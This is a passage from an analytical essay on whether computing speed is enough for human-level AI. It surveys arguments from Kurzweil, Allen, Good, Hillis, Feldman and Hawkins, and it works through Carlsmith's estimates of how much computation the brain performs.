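AI Impacts' reconstruction of the argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, lists three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought each was unlikely to succeed by 2045. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow research, because the more scientists understand about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. Duplicating a brain wouldn't avoid this problem. In a passage quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they point out that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts function together.

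People can sometimes build things that work before they can explain them, so it is doubtful that they must understand intelligence before they can write an intelligent program. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) first complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book whose title he was parodying. He then defended his trends, which Allen and Greaves had said "will work until they don't". Nobody can predict the path of one particle in a gas, he argued, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behavior of the whole gas very precisely. In the same way, individual technology projects are unpredictable, while the overall price and capacity of computing follow a smooth path. When one technology reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, there is pressure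 to find the next. Even if all this is right, it mostly concerns hardware, so it doesn't answer Allen and Greaves's argument that better hardware would not be enough.

Kurzweil's argument from the genome bears more directly on the program. He took Allen to be claiming that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique. He replied that this would require hundreds of trillions of bytes of design information, while the genome supplies only tens of millions. He concluded that the brain must repeat a limited number of designs many times, as with the roughly one billion pattern-recognition mechanisms in the cortex. In his earlier reply to Lanier, he had estimated the useful information in the genome at 23 million bytes, less than in Microsoft Word.

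This is a good reason to doubt that the brain's initial design is hopelessly complicated. But a short program can be very hard to find, just as a safe can be hard to open even if its combination has only a few digits. The genome also specifies a brain that has not yet learned anything. Kurzweil agreed that experience adds a significant amount of information but replied that AI systems can learn too.

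AI Impacts found that Allen and Greaves gave too little support for their claim that progress was too slow, and noted that people with at least as much expertise disagreed. Settling the matter would require comparable measures of how fast brain science and AI are advancing and how far they have to go. Kurzweil's case has the same gap, since he didn't show how much knowledge of the brain would be enough. He and Allen agreed that a fast machine also needs the right software, but disagreed about how long it would take to get it.

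### Whether any program would be enough

The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle reject the assumption, shared by all these writers, that the right program would be enough. Penrose starts from Gödel's theorem, which says that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements. He argues that human mathematicians can see the truth of statements that such a system cannot prove, so their thinking must involve something no computer can do. Turing had answered an argument of this kind in 1950 by noting that although every particular machine has proven limits, people had only asserted that the human intellect has none. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The man gives good answers without understanding a word, and Searle concludes that running a program is not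 sufficient for understanding. His argument leaves open whether a computer could do every cognitive task as well as a person, while Penrose's implies that it could not. Speed is irrelevant to both arguments, because Penrose's applies to computers of any speed and Searle's man would still not understand Chinese if he followed the rules faster.

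## The view that the organisation of the hardware matters more than its speed

Some writers accepted that computers would have much faster parts than brains, but thought that engineers were arranging those parts wrongly. A brain has billions of cells working at once, whereas nearly every computer in the decades after 1950 had a single processor, which fetched data from a separate memory and carried out one instruction after another.

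### Good's ultraparallel machine

The statistician I. J. Good made an early version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by 1980 and thought computers would probably become about a million times faster than the brain. But he estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses, all working in parallel. He concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel".

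Good didn't calculate how parallel the machine would have to be, but his figures give a rough answer. Each part is a million times as fast as a neuron and so, as with Turing's margin of safety, could do the work of a million neurons. Five billion neurons would then require 5,000 parts. If each synapse takes a separate pulse, and each neuron has a thousand synapses, the machine would need five million parts. Good also mentions a conference speaker's estimate of 300,000 synapses per neuron, which would raise the total to 1.5 billion parts.

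All these totals rest on the assumption that the machine must update every neuron a thousand times a second. A typical neuron fires about once a second, so a machine that computed only when a neuron fired could use a thousandth as many parts. That would be 5,000 parts if each neuron had a thousand synapses, or five if the machine could handle all of a neuron's synapses in one pulse. Good's argument is therefore a reason to use more than one processor, but it doesn't establish whether the machine needs a few or a billion.

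Good himself wasn't certain that the machine had to be ultraparallel. Neurons are unreliable, and some die during a person's lifetime, so he thought the brain must depend partly on redundancy, such as several cells doing the same job. A computer with reliable parts might need far fewer operations, and he considered it "just possible" that such a machine would not have to be ultraparallel. But if the machine would otherwise need 5,000 parts, a single part would be enough only if 4,999 of every 5,000 operations in the brain were redundant.

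Memory was another reason he wanted a parallel machine. He estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and computers could already store that many. But he was impressed by how easily people recall the right one. An index lets a serial computer find a statement by its wording without reading all the others. People, however, usually remember what a statement meant and forget how it was worded, and meaning is much harder to index.

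Good imagined a large network of artificial neurons, perhaps connected by tiny radio transmitters and receivers. Two neurons would be connected if they used nearly the same frequency, and learning would consist of tuning them more closely. He thought simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per neuron. He wrote that the network would learn from experience, and that its instructor would teach it much as one teaches a child, provided that the designers chose the right parameters and connected the network properly to its inputs and outputs. That is a large proviso, and someone who shared McCarthy's view could say that choosing the right parameters is most of the problem of finding the program.

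### Hillis and the idle silicon

Danny Hillis, the computer designer who recalled that early AI machines were thousands of times too slow, arrived at MIT in 1974 intending to become a neurobiologist. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of William Daniel (Danny) Hillis II* (2008), he describes an AI laboratory where every project shared one PDP-10 computer. Programs were making good progress on chess and calculus, which people find hard, but recognising a face proved very difficult. Hillis knew that the brain recognises faces with cells that take milliseconds to switch, so he wanted to connect large numbers of cheap processors. Experts told him this was pointless because of Amdahl's law, which describes the limited gains from adding processors.

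Hillis's doctoral thesis, *The Connection Machine* (1985), starts with a Picasso picture that most people would immediately describe as a group of people and horses. Hillis thinks programmers could plausibly write a program to produce such descriptions, but that the fastest computers would need many days to run it. He asks why computers are so much slower than people at this task when their parts are a million times faster than neurons.

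He estimated that the brain has 10<sup>10</sup> neurons, each switching at most a thousand times a second, which gives 10<sup>13</sup> switching events a second. A large computer might have 10<sup>9</sup> transistors, each switching up to 10<sup>9</sup> times a second, which gives 10<sup>18</sup>. The thesis gives this as 10,000 times the brain's rate, but by these figures it is 100,000 times. By either ratio, the computer should have been far better than the brain at describing pictures, but it was far worse.

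Hillis's explanation was that almost all the transistors were idle. Early computers had fast, expensive processors made of vacuum tubes and slow, cheap memories made of other components, so it made sense to separate the two and keep the processor busy. By 1985, engineers made both from the same silicon but still kept them apart. The processor took up only two or three per cent of the silicon, and the rest was memory, of which the machine used only a few locations at a time. Hillis estimated that less than a tenth of one per cent of the theoretically possible switching events took place.

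Hillis's explanation doesn't quite fit his own numbers. A tenth of one per cent of 10<sup>18</sup> is 10<sup>15</sup>, which is still a hundred times his figure for the brain. The computer's figure could be lower, since he says "less than", but the brain's figure is also too high, because it assumes that every neuron fires as fast as it can. The brain's figure is higher than the computer's only if each of its events counts for more. If one spike counts as a thousand events because it reaches a thousand synapses, the brain's maximum rises to 10<sup>16</sup>, ten times the computer's figure. The program may also have been at fault, since Hillis acknowledges that researchers didn't yet know all the methods involved in thinking.

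Hillis is more convincing about what happens as computers grow. It is easy to add memory to a machine but hard to see how to enlarge its processor, so a larger machine has even more idle silicon. A faster processor doesn't solve this, because the machine spends most of its time moving data between processor and memory. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck. If Hillis is right, making the processor a thousand times faster may improve the machine's performance very little.

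His solution was to give each small piece of memory its own simple processor. To smooth a picture of a million pixels, for example, a computer can replace each pixel with the average of its four neighbours. With one processor per pixel, all the processors collect their neighbours' values simultaneously, and the machine does four million arithmetic operations in the time normally needed for four.

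Hillis was most interested in common-sense knowledge. He wanted to give each concept its own processor, with the processor for "apple" linked to the one for "red". To find how two concepts are related, the machine would send a signal from the first concept's processor to all its neighbours, which would pass it on until it reached the second. In a large random network with about a hundred links per concept, nearly any two concepts are at most three links apart. The search therefore takes about three rounds of signals, whereas a serial computer might have to examine a huge number of links one by one. The machine must be able to change which processors are connected, because different problems have different patterns of links.

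### How far the Connection Machine got

Hillis co-founded a company, Thinking Machines, to build the computer. His 1987 *Scientific American* article, also called *The Connection Machine*, describes a version with 65,536 processors. That is one for each pixel in a 256 by 256 picture, the size Moravec had used in his comparison with the PDP-10. Hillis had suggested about a million processors in his thesis.

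In Web of Stories' *AI and why I built the Connection Machine*, recorded in 2016, Hillis says he built the machine partly to run much larger neural networks. He thinks that it multiplied the possible number of artificial neurons by perhaps 10,000, but that this was still a thousand to a million times too few. More recent machines were big enough, and people had enough data to train the networks. He says these networks use "pretty much" exactly the algorithms that people imagined in the 1950s and 1960s, and that "it just required more neurons".

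By this account, a better arrangement of the hardware helped but was far from sufficient, and the remaining problem was mostly a lack of computing power and data. That is close to Moravec's view. Hillis probably gives the early algorithms too much credit, though, because researchers train modern networks with back-propagation, a method of working out how each weight contributed to an error, which became popular only in 1986.

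### The hundred-step rule

The slowness of neurons also limits what kind of program the brain can run. In *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made an earlier version of Bostrom's argument about sequential steps, which became known as the hundred-step rule. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) gives the examples of naming a picture and deciding whether a sound is an English noun. People can do either in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, so if each step takes five milliseconds, there is time for only a hundred steps in a row. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps and were much less versatile.

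A hundred steps can still involve a lot of computation. If all of the brain's roughly 10<sup>11</sup> neurons took part in every step, they would perform 10<sup>13</sup> updates in half a second. A serial computer performing a billion updates a second would need nearly three hours to do the same. The real total must be smaller, since most neurons are silent at any moment, but the comparison helps explain why Hillis wanted more processors.

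The brain cannot solve a problem by trying every possibility at once. In *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (1986), Feldman considers a brain that has a separate neuron to detect each line between two points in the eye's image. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye, so this brain would need about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> neurons for the task, several times the number in a real brain. Neurons also cannot send each other long messages. Feldman calculates that at 100 spikes a second, a neuron can pass on about five bits, enough for one letter of the alphabet. He and others therefore concluded that the brain's knowledge must be in its pattern of connections, and they called their models "connectionist".

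Those connections are hard to copy in electronics. Feldman and colleagues acknowledged that electronic switches were a million times faster than neurons but considered connectivity a much more serious limit for artificial systems. A neuron can connect to thousands of others, while an element on a conventional chip rarely sent its output to even six. In an essay published by the Long Now Foundation, Hillis writes that as switches become smaller and cheaper, wires take up most of a computer's space and account for most of its cost.

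The hundred-step rule is good evidence about how brains work, at least for quick tasks. Feldman thought it ruled out any conventional computer as a model of the brain. But it doesn't show that a machine must work the same way to be as intelligent. The brain may use short, wide computations because its cells are too slow and unreliable for long ones. As Luo explains in Nautilus, errors accumulate over a long chain of steps, so each step has to be precise. If each step were right 99 per cent of the time, a chain of a hundred would succeed only 37 per cent of the time, and a chain of a million almost never. Electronic parts are fast and reliable enough for much longer chains, which fits Good's suspicion that a computer might not need to be as parallel as a brain.

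The rule also has little bearing on slow thinking, because a mathematician who works on a proof for an hour has time for 720,000 steps of five milliseconds each.

### Hawkins on memory and computation

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm Computing, drew a stronger conclusion in his book *On Intelligence* (2004). He pointed out that a hundred computer instructions are barely enough to move one character on a screen. He argued that a parallel computer couldn't do anything as difficult as recognising a picture in a hundred steps, as the brain does, however many processors it had. He concluded that the brain must be doing something other than very fast computation. He proposed that the cortex stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what will come next, finding most of its answers in memory instead of calculating them. If so, computers could become much faster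 without becoming more like brains.

Hawkins's comparison counts one step in the brain as one computer instruction, but in a single step millions of neurons may each combine thousands of signals. A serial computer would need billions of instructions to do the same. Modern image classifiers show that a machine can also do a lot in a few large steps. ResNet-152, the network in Carlsmith's example, has 152 layers. Each layer has to wait for the one before, but most of the arithmetic within a layer can happen at once. The network performs 10<sup>10</sup> operations per picture, an average of 66 million per layer.

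The match with the brain is only approximate. A neuron combines its thousand inputs in one step, while a circuit that adds numbers in pairs needs ten rounds to add a thousand. So 152 layers take more than 152 electronic steps. But each step is so short that the chip still finishes well within half a second, and Hawkins's claim that no parallel computer could do the job in so few stages looks wrong.

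Hawkins was right that memory matters. ResNet-152's weights store what it learned from its training pictures. But the network also has to multiply and add to label pictures it has never seen, so it needs both memory and computation. Hawkins could still reply that recognising photographs is a small part of intelligence, and that the cortex relies heavily on feedback and timing, which a network of this kind lacks.

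### Organisation supplied by software

The chips that run ResNet-152 are highly parallel, as Good and Hillis recommended, but they are not wired like a brain. They keep most of their data in separate memory, and their arithmetic units have far fewer connections than the thousands a neuron has. ResNet-152's connections exist in software, as a list of weights that the chip fetches and multiplies.

In the 1980s, Feldman's connectionist group at Rochester simulated its networks on ordinary computers and on a parallel machine called the Butterfly. The researchers could simulate any pattern of connections they wanted, but networks with very many connections ran slowly. As in McCarthy's slow-run test, the arrangement of the hardware affects how long a program takes, and therefore whether anyone can use it, but not the answer it eventually gives.

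The psychologist David Rumelhart, in *The Architecture of Mind*, argues that the hardware also matters because it influences which programs people think of writing. Any given design makes some methods easy to carry out and others awkward, so researchers who use only serial computers will tend to come up with serial theories. He recalls that when a sceptical student asked whether his theories of the mind would have been different if computers had been parallel, he conceded that they might well have been.

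## How much computing the brain does

The argument from speed compares the speed of machines with R, the rate at which the brain works. Nobody can measure R directly, because neurons don't do arithmetic on stored numbers. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge nearby is steel. One can ask how many bricks would be enough for a bridge that does the same job, and the steel bridge offers some evidence about the answer, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to.

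He therefore asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. His examples include solving a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a paper for the journal *Nature* within a week. Only the results count, so the machine doesn't have to work like a brain. He also assumes that it has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy, which is often untrue of real machines.

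An amount of computing that is enough may be far more than necessary. If 100,000 bricks are enough for a bridge, a better engineer might manage with 20,000. So even a perfect estimate of how much computing is enough wouldn't refute McCarthy, who believed that a good enough program could run on the computers of 1976. Paul Christiano, who advised on Carlsmith's study, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, no program could do those tasks with much less computation than the brain uses.

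Estimates of how much computing the brain does vary widely when the question is vague. Those that Carlsmith collected run from about 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second to 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP/s. The highest, from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, is for simulating the random behavior of single molecules. A machine could probably review a paper without copying a brain in that much detail.

### Counting spikes

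Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing power needed to model how brain cells signal to each other. He reasons that what happens inside a cell matters to a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends. A model that produces the same signals as the cell from the same inputs can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

The best-understood signals are spikes arriving at synapses. The basic calculation multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes each receives per second, and then by the FLOPs needed to model one spike at one synapse. With low values, this gives

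10<sup>14</sup> synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s.

With high values, it gives

10<sup>15</sup> synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOPs = 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

One FLOP may be enough to model a spike's effect on the receiving cell's voltage, because a program can do this by adding one number to another. The numbers don't have to be very precise, and Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would do.

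The allowance of 100 FLOPs covers several complications. The effect of a real spike rises and fades over time, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOPs for modelling this over 20 milliseconds. Synapses are also unreliable. The chance that a spike releases any chemical ranges from under 10 per cent at some synapses to over 90 per cent at others. Carlsmith thinks a program could imitate this with little computation, since adding noise is usually easier than removing it.

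The table starts from 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, one spike per second and 10 FLOPs per spike, which together give 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. Each row changes one assumption.

| Change | Result (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> synapses | 10<sup>16</sup> |
| 0.1 spikes per second | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| 10 spikes per second | 10<sup>16</sup> |
| 100 spikes per second | 10<sup>17</sup> |
| 1 FLOP per spike | 10<sup>14</sup> |
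| 100 FLOPs per spike | 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Update every synapse each millisecond, spike or no spike | 10<sup>18</sup> |

Several older estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second. Bostrom did so in 1998 and arrived at 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. With Carlsmith's firing rates, the same calculation would give a result 100 to 1,000 times lower.

The last row has the largest effect, and it concerns the program rather than the brain. Many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step, although nearly all synapses are idle at any given moment. Carlsmith assumes that a better program could skip the idle synapses. This is reasonable for estimating how many operations the task needs, but chips often perform the unnecessary operations anyway.

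The brain also learns, and the usual view is that it does so mostly by changing the strength of its synapses. The simplest models strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two cells it joins, which takes perhaps three to five FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the method engineers use to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. In a more complex model, each synapse has several hidden quantities that change at different speeds, which might multiply the computation by as much as 30. All of these fit within 100 FLOPs per spike.

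Nobody knows how the brain learns, and Carlsmith considers this one of his largest uncertainties. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain might also adjust its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane. There are far more ion channels than synapses, so learning could take much more computing.

Brain cells also signal in other ways. Neurons release larger molecules called neuropeptides, which drift through the space between cells. Glia, the brain's other cells, are about as numerous as neurons and can respond to them. Carlsmith doubts that these mechanisms add much to the total, mainly because they tend to be slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than spikes. For instance, a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of neuropeptide. These are good reasons to expect the mechanisms to add little, but a rare event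 could still take a lot of computing to model if its effects were complicated enough.

### Imitating a single neuron

So far the calculation covers what arrives at a neuron, but a program must also work out when the neuron fires. This can take a lot of computing even though there are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, because a neuron could fire at any moment and many models recalculate its state a thousand times a second or more.

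The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the model. A unit in an ordinary artificial neural network adds up its inputs and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing any negative number with zero. The Hodgkin–Huxley model uses equations for the electric currents through the membrane and needs about 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond. Eugene Izhikevich argues that his simpler pair of equations can produce the same kinds of firing with 13 FLOPs per millisecond. Carlsmith considers Izhikevich's model a decent default and Hodgkin–Huxley more than the task requires.

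All three models treat the neuron as a single point. A real neuron receives most of its input through branching fibers called dendrites, and a branch can combine its own inputs before passing on the result. Modeling this need not add much computation. In Carlsmith's example, a point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 FLOPs to add them up and 10 to apply the final rule, or 1,010 in all. If ten branches instead each add up 100 inputs and apply a rule of their own, and the cell body then combines the ten results, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOPs.

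In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London give the best evidence for a much higher figure. They simulated in detail a pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell, from a rat's cortex. They fed the simulation random input through 1,278 synaptic channels and recorded its voltage and spikes every millisecond. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict the output from the input, adding layers until the predictions were good enough.

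According to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021), an artificial neural network needed between five and eight layers of up to 256 units each to represent one biological neuron, usually about 1,000 units in total. Beniaguev had expected three or four layers to be enough. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the researchers' own institute, gives a total of 600 to 900 units. The version Carlsmith examined had seven layers of 128 units, or 896 units in total.

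The network scored 0.991 on the area under a curve of correct detections against false alarms. This means that if one picks a random millisecond with a spike and another without, the network gives the first a higher chance of a spike 99.1 per cent of the time. Quanta describes the result as 99 per cent accuracy, but the score isn't the percentage of spikes the network got right.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. Their effect depends on both the incoming chemical and the voltage of the surrounding branch, so neighbouring inputs can reinforce each other. In their 2019 preprint, Beniaguev and colleagues reported that a network with a single hidden layer was enough when they left these receptors out.

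The seven-layer network performs about nine million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond of the neuron's activity. That is about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s, so 10<sup>11</sup> such neurons would need 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. Multiplying by every neuron in the brain is generous, because most of them are small cells in the cerebellum. But counting only the 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex still gives about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s.

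Extra layers add little to this computation. The first layer does more than 60 per cent of the multiplications, because it reads all 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that the network performs nearly as well with four layers as with seven, but removing three layers would save less than a fifth of the work.

A better design saves far more computation. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that imitates the same simulated cell to the same standard with 8,104 adjustable numbers instead of about ten million. The model first adds up neighbouring inputs, much as a branch of the dendrite does, and its memory is a small set of internal quantities that fade slowly. If each adjustable number takes about one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the total for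 10<sup>11</sup> neurons falls to about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s.

| Model of one neuron | Approximate cost for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| Unit in an artificial network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Izhikevich's model | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Spieler and colleagues' model | 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' seven-layer network | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
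| Detailed simulation of the cell | 10<sup>24</sup>, very roughly |

The last three rows describe the same neuron, but the computation used to imitate it varies by a factor of more than 100,000. The figure of 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> therefore reflects an inefficient method of imitation more than it reflects the neuron. London told Quanta Magazine that needing 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate a biological neuron doesn't mean the biological one is exactly 1,000 times as complex.

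Imitating a neuron is also harder than doing the neuron's work. Carlsmith notes that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does. Spieler and colleagues likewise acknowledge that real neurons don't have to reproduce another cell's output. Much of the exact timing of spikes may not matter to the brain either. When Izhikevich changed a single spike in a large simulation, the whole pattern of firing reorganised within half a second, yet real brains keep working despite constant small disturbances of this kind.

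Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a real cortical neuron something that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do a great deal of useful computation, but Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that it would work.

The simulated neuron may also be too simple. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told Quanta that the study compares one model with another, and that a real neuron may do more than the simulation includes. Human neurons may also be harder to imitate than rat ones. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) compares one simulated cell from each species and finds that networks of every depth tested predict the human cell less accurately. The human cell has larger and more complex dendrites, and its NMDA receptors respond more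 steeply to voltage. This difference is a reason to raise the estimate somewhat, but it doesn't show how much of the extra complexity a person uses in thinking.

### Scaling up from the eye

Carlsmith's functional method avoids modelling neurons. It takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up the cost. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, used the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million fibres leave it, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and it handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take

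1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second.

Moravec put the brain's volume at 100,000 times the retina's, which gave his total of 10<sup>14</sup>. In an earlier version, he scaled by the number of neurons and got 10<sup>13</sup>. The neuron counts in his 1998 chapter, 100 billion for the brain and 100 million for the retina, would give a factor of only 1,000 and a total of 10<sup>12</sup>. Carlsmith gets factors from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one scales by volume, neurons, synapses or energy.

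Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina can anticipate where a moving object is going, signal that something expected is missing, and adapt to changes in lighting. In his summary of the work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith estimates that recent neural networks that predict the retina's output would need 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s for a whole retina. Scaling this up to the brain gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, compared with 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> from Moravec's figure. He considers the higher range only weak evidence, partly because these networks may use much more computation than the task requires.

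Moravec's total allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one. He was counting instead on very efficient programs that would reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons at a time. Programmers had written something like that for edge detection, but for most of the brain his estimate depends on equally efficient programs that nobody had found.

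Another estimate starts from the visual cortex, because neural networks can sort photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. One of them, EfficientNet-B2, needs about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per picture, or 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. The visual cortex contains perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons. If the network did everything the visual cortex does, the whole brain would need only 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s.

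But the visual cortex also helps guide movement and predict what will happen next, and the network makes mistakes that people don't. Suppose sorting pictures is one per cent of the region's work, and matching people fully would take ten times as much computation. The total then rises to between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup>. The one per cent and the factor of ten are both guesses, and changing them could move the total almost anywhere in the mechanistic range. Carlsmith treats estimates of this kind as weak evidence that his range isn't much too low.

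### The energy limit

Physics offers a way to set an upper limit without knowing how the brain works. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of energy as heat. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At a body temperature of 310 kelvins, this is

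1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules.

The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. Erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. Carlsmith cites Sandberg's higher estimate of 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup>, but it uses less than half the correct energy per bit.

The real rate is probably far lower. Carlsmith mentions a 1998 study that estimated that synapses and cells use 10<sup>5</sup> to 10<sup>8</sup> times the minimum energy. If that were true of the whole brain, the brain would process only about 7 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits per second. By contrast, if each FLOP erased just one bit, a brain that performed the 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s of the seven-layer network would need nearly a third of its energy for those operations, even at the theoretical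 minimum.

These limits apply to erased bits, so turning them into a limit on FLOP/s requires assuming that the brain's work needs no more FLOPs than the brain erases bits. An ordinary chip erases many bits for each FLOP, which gives the assumption some support. But some processes that happen quickly in nature take many operations to calculate. A soap film stretched across a bent wire settles almost at once into a surface of small area, while a computer may need millions of operations to find the same shape. If the brain relies on processes like that, a machine might need more FLOPs than the energy limit suggests. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, though he thinks it unlikely that the brain's tasks require more than the limit.

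### Communication and output

AI Impacts compared brains and computers by how fast they move information. It measured this in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of links in a large network that a computer can follow each second. In the brain, a spike crossing a synapse counts as following one link. AI Impacts estimated that the brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses and that neurons fire 0.1 to 2 times per second on average, which gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> TEPS. The computers in its small sample had about 1.7 billion TEPS for every 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, its computing power would be about 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

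This method starts from the same count of spikes at synapses as the mechanistic method, so it is not an independent check. It adds only the ratio, which amounts to almost 600 FLOPs per spike. The ratio is so high because computers are much better at arithmetic than at following links, and there is no obvious reason for brains to have the same weakness. Carlsmith discusses the method only briefly and says he hasn't vetted the estimates.

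People have also tried to judge the brain's computing power from its output. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that various human movements convey about 10 to 40 bits per second. Meister and Jieyu Zheng have since estimated the rate for human behavior in general at about 10 bits per second, which is very low compared with even the lowest estimates of the brain's FLOP/s.

But a short answer can take a lot of computing. In a chess position with 32 legal moves, a player's choice conveys at most five bits, yet Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second to choose well. Carlsmith gives the example of factoring a number of about 800 bits into two primes. This took the equivalent of roughly 900 years of work by one processor core, though the primes together are also only about 800 bits long. The figure of 10 bits per second therefore measures how slowly people act on the world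 and doesn't limit how much computing they do first.

### How far the range has narrowed

Carlsmith concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent. These are personal judgments, and he points out that he is not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. He consulted more than 30 experts but didn't try to choose a representative group, and he suspects that the selection favoured people sympathetic to lower figures.

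The experts often disagreed about where to put the burden of proof. Some start with simple models that have had some success and want evidence before adding anything, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and want evidence before leaving anything out. Because there is so little data, their estimates depend largely on where they start. Carlsmith finds the arguments for figures below his range more convincing than those for figures above it, partly because evolution had to build the brain from slow parts and could never redesign it from scratch.

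Research on single neurons since 2020 hasn't narrowed the range of estimates much. Spieler and colleagues greatly weakened the best argument for the 10<sup>21</sup> estimate, while the 2025 comparison of human and rat neurons suggests that figures based on rat cells may be too low. Neither study shows how much of a neuron's behavior matters for thinking, which is the main thing we need to know.

Even a precise figure for the brain's computing would not settle whether a machine that fast could do what the brain does. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Running a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron would take less than 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what a current chip can do. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations, and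 he didn't think computing power was the main obstacle.

The amount of hardware needed to match a human brain's computing is still very uncertain. If 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough, a single Rubin chip is about four times as fast as necessary. If it takes 10<sup>21</sup>, we would need 250,000 such chips running at full speed, or more than six of the 40,000-chip installations that NVIDIA describes.

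## How much of a parallel machine's speed can be used

A chip's peak throughput is the rate it would reach if every arithmetic unit did useful work in every clock cycle. Real programs rarely come close, because some units sit idle when the work doesn't divide evenly and others wait for data or for another unit's result. So a machine that had to sustain 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s would need more than 250,000 Rubin chips.

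### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the serial part of a program, which has to run one step at a time, limits how much extra processors can help. If N processors can share a fraction p of the work, they finish the program faster than one processor would by a factor of

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/N).

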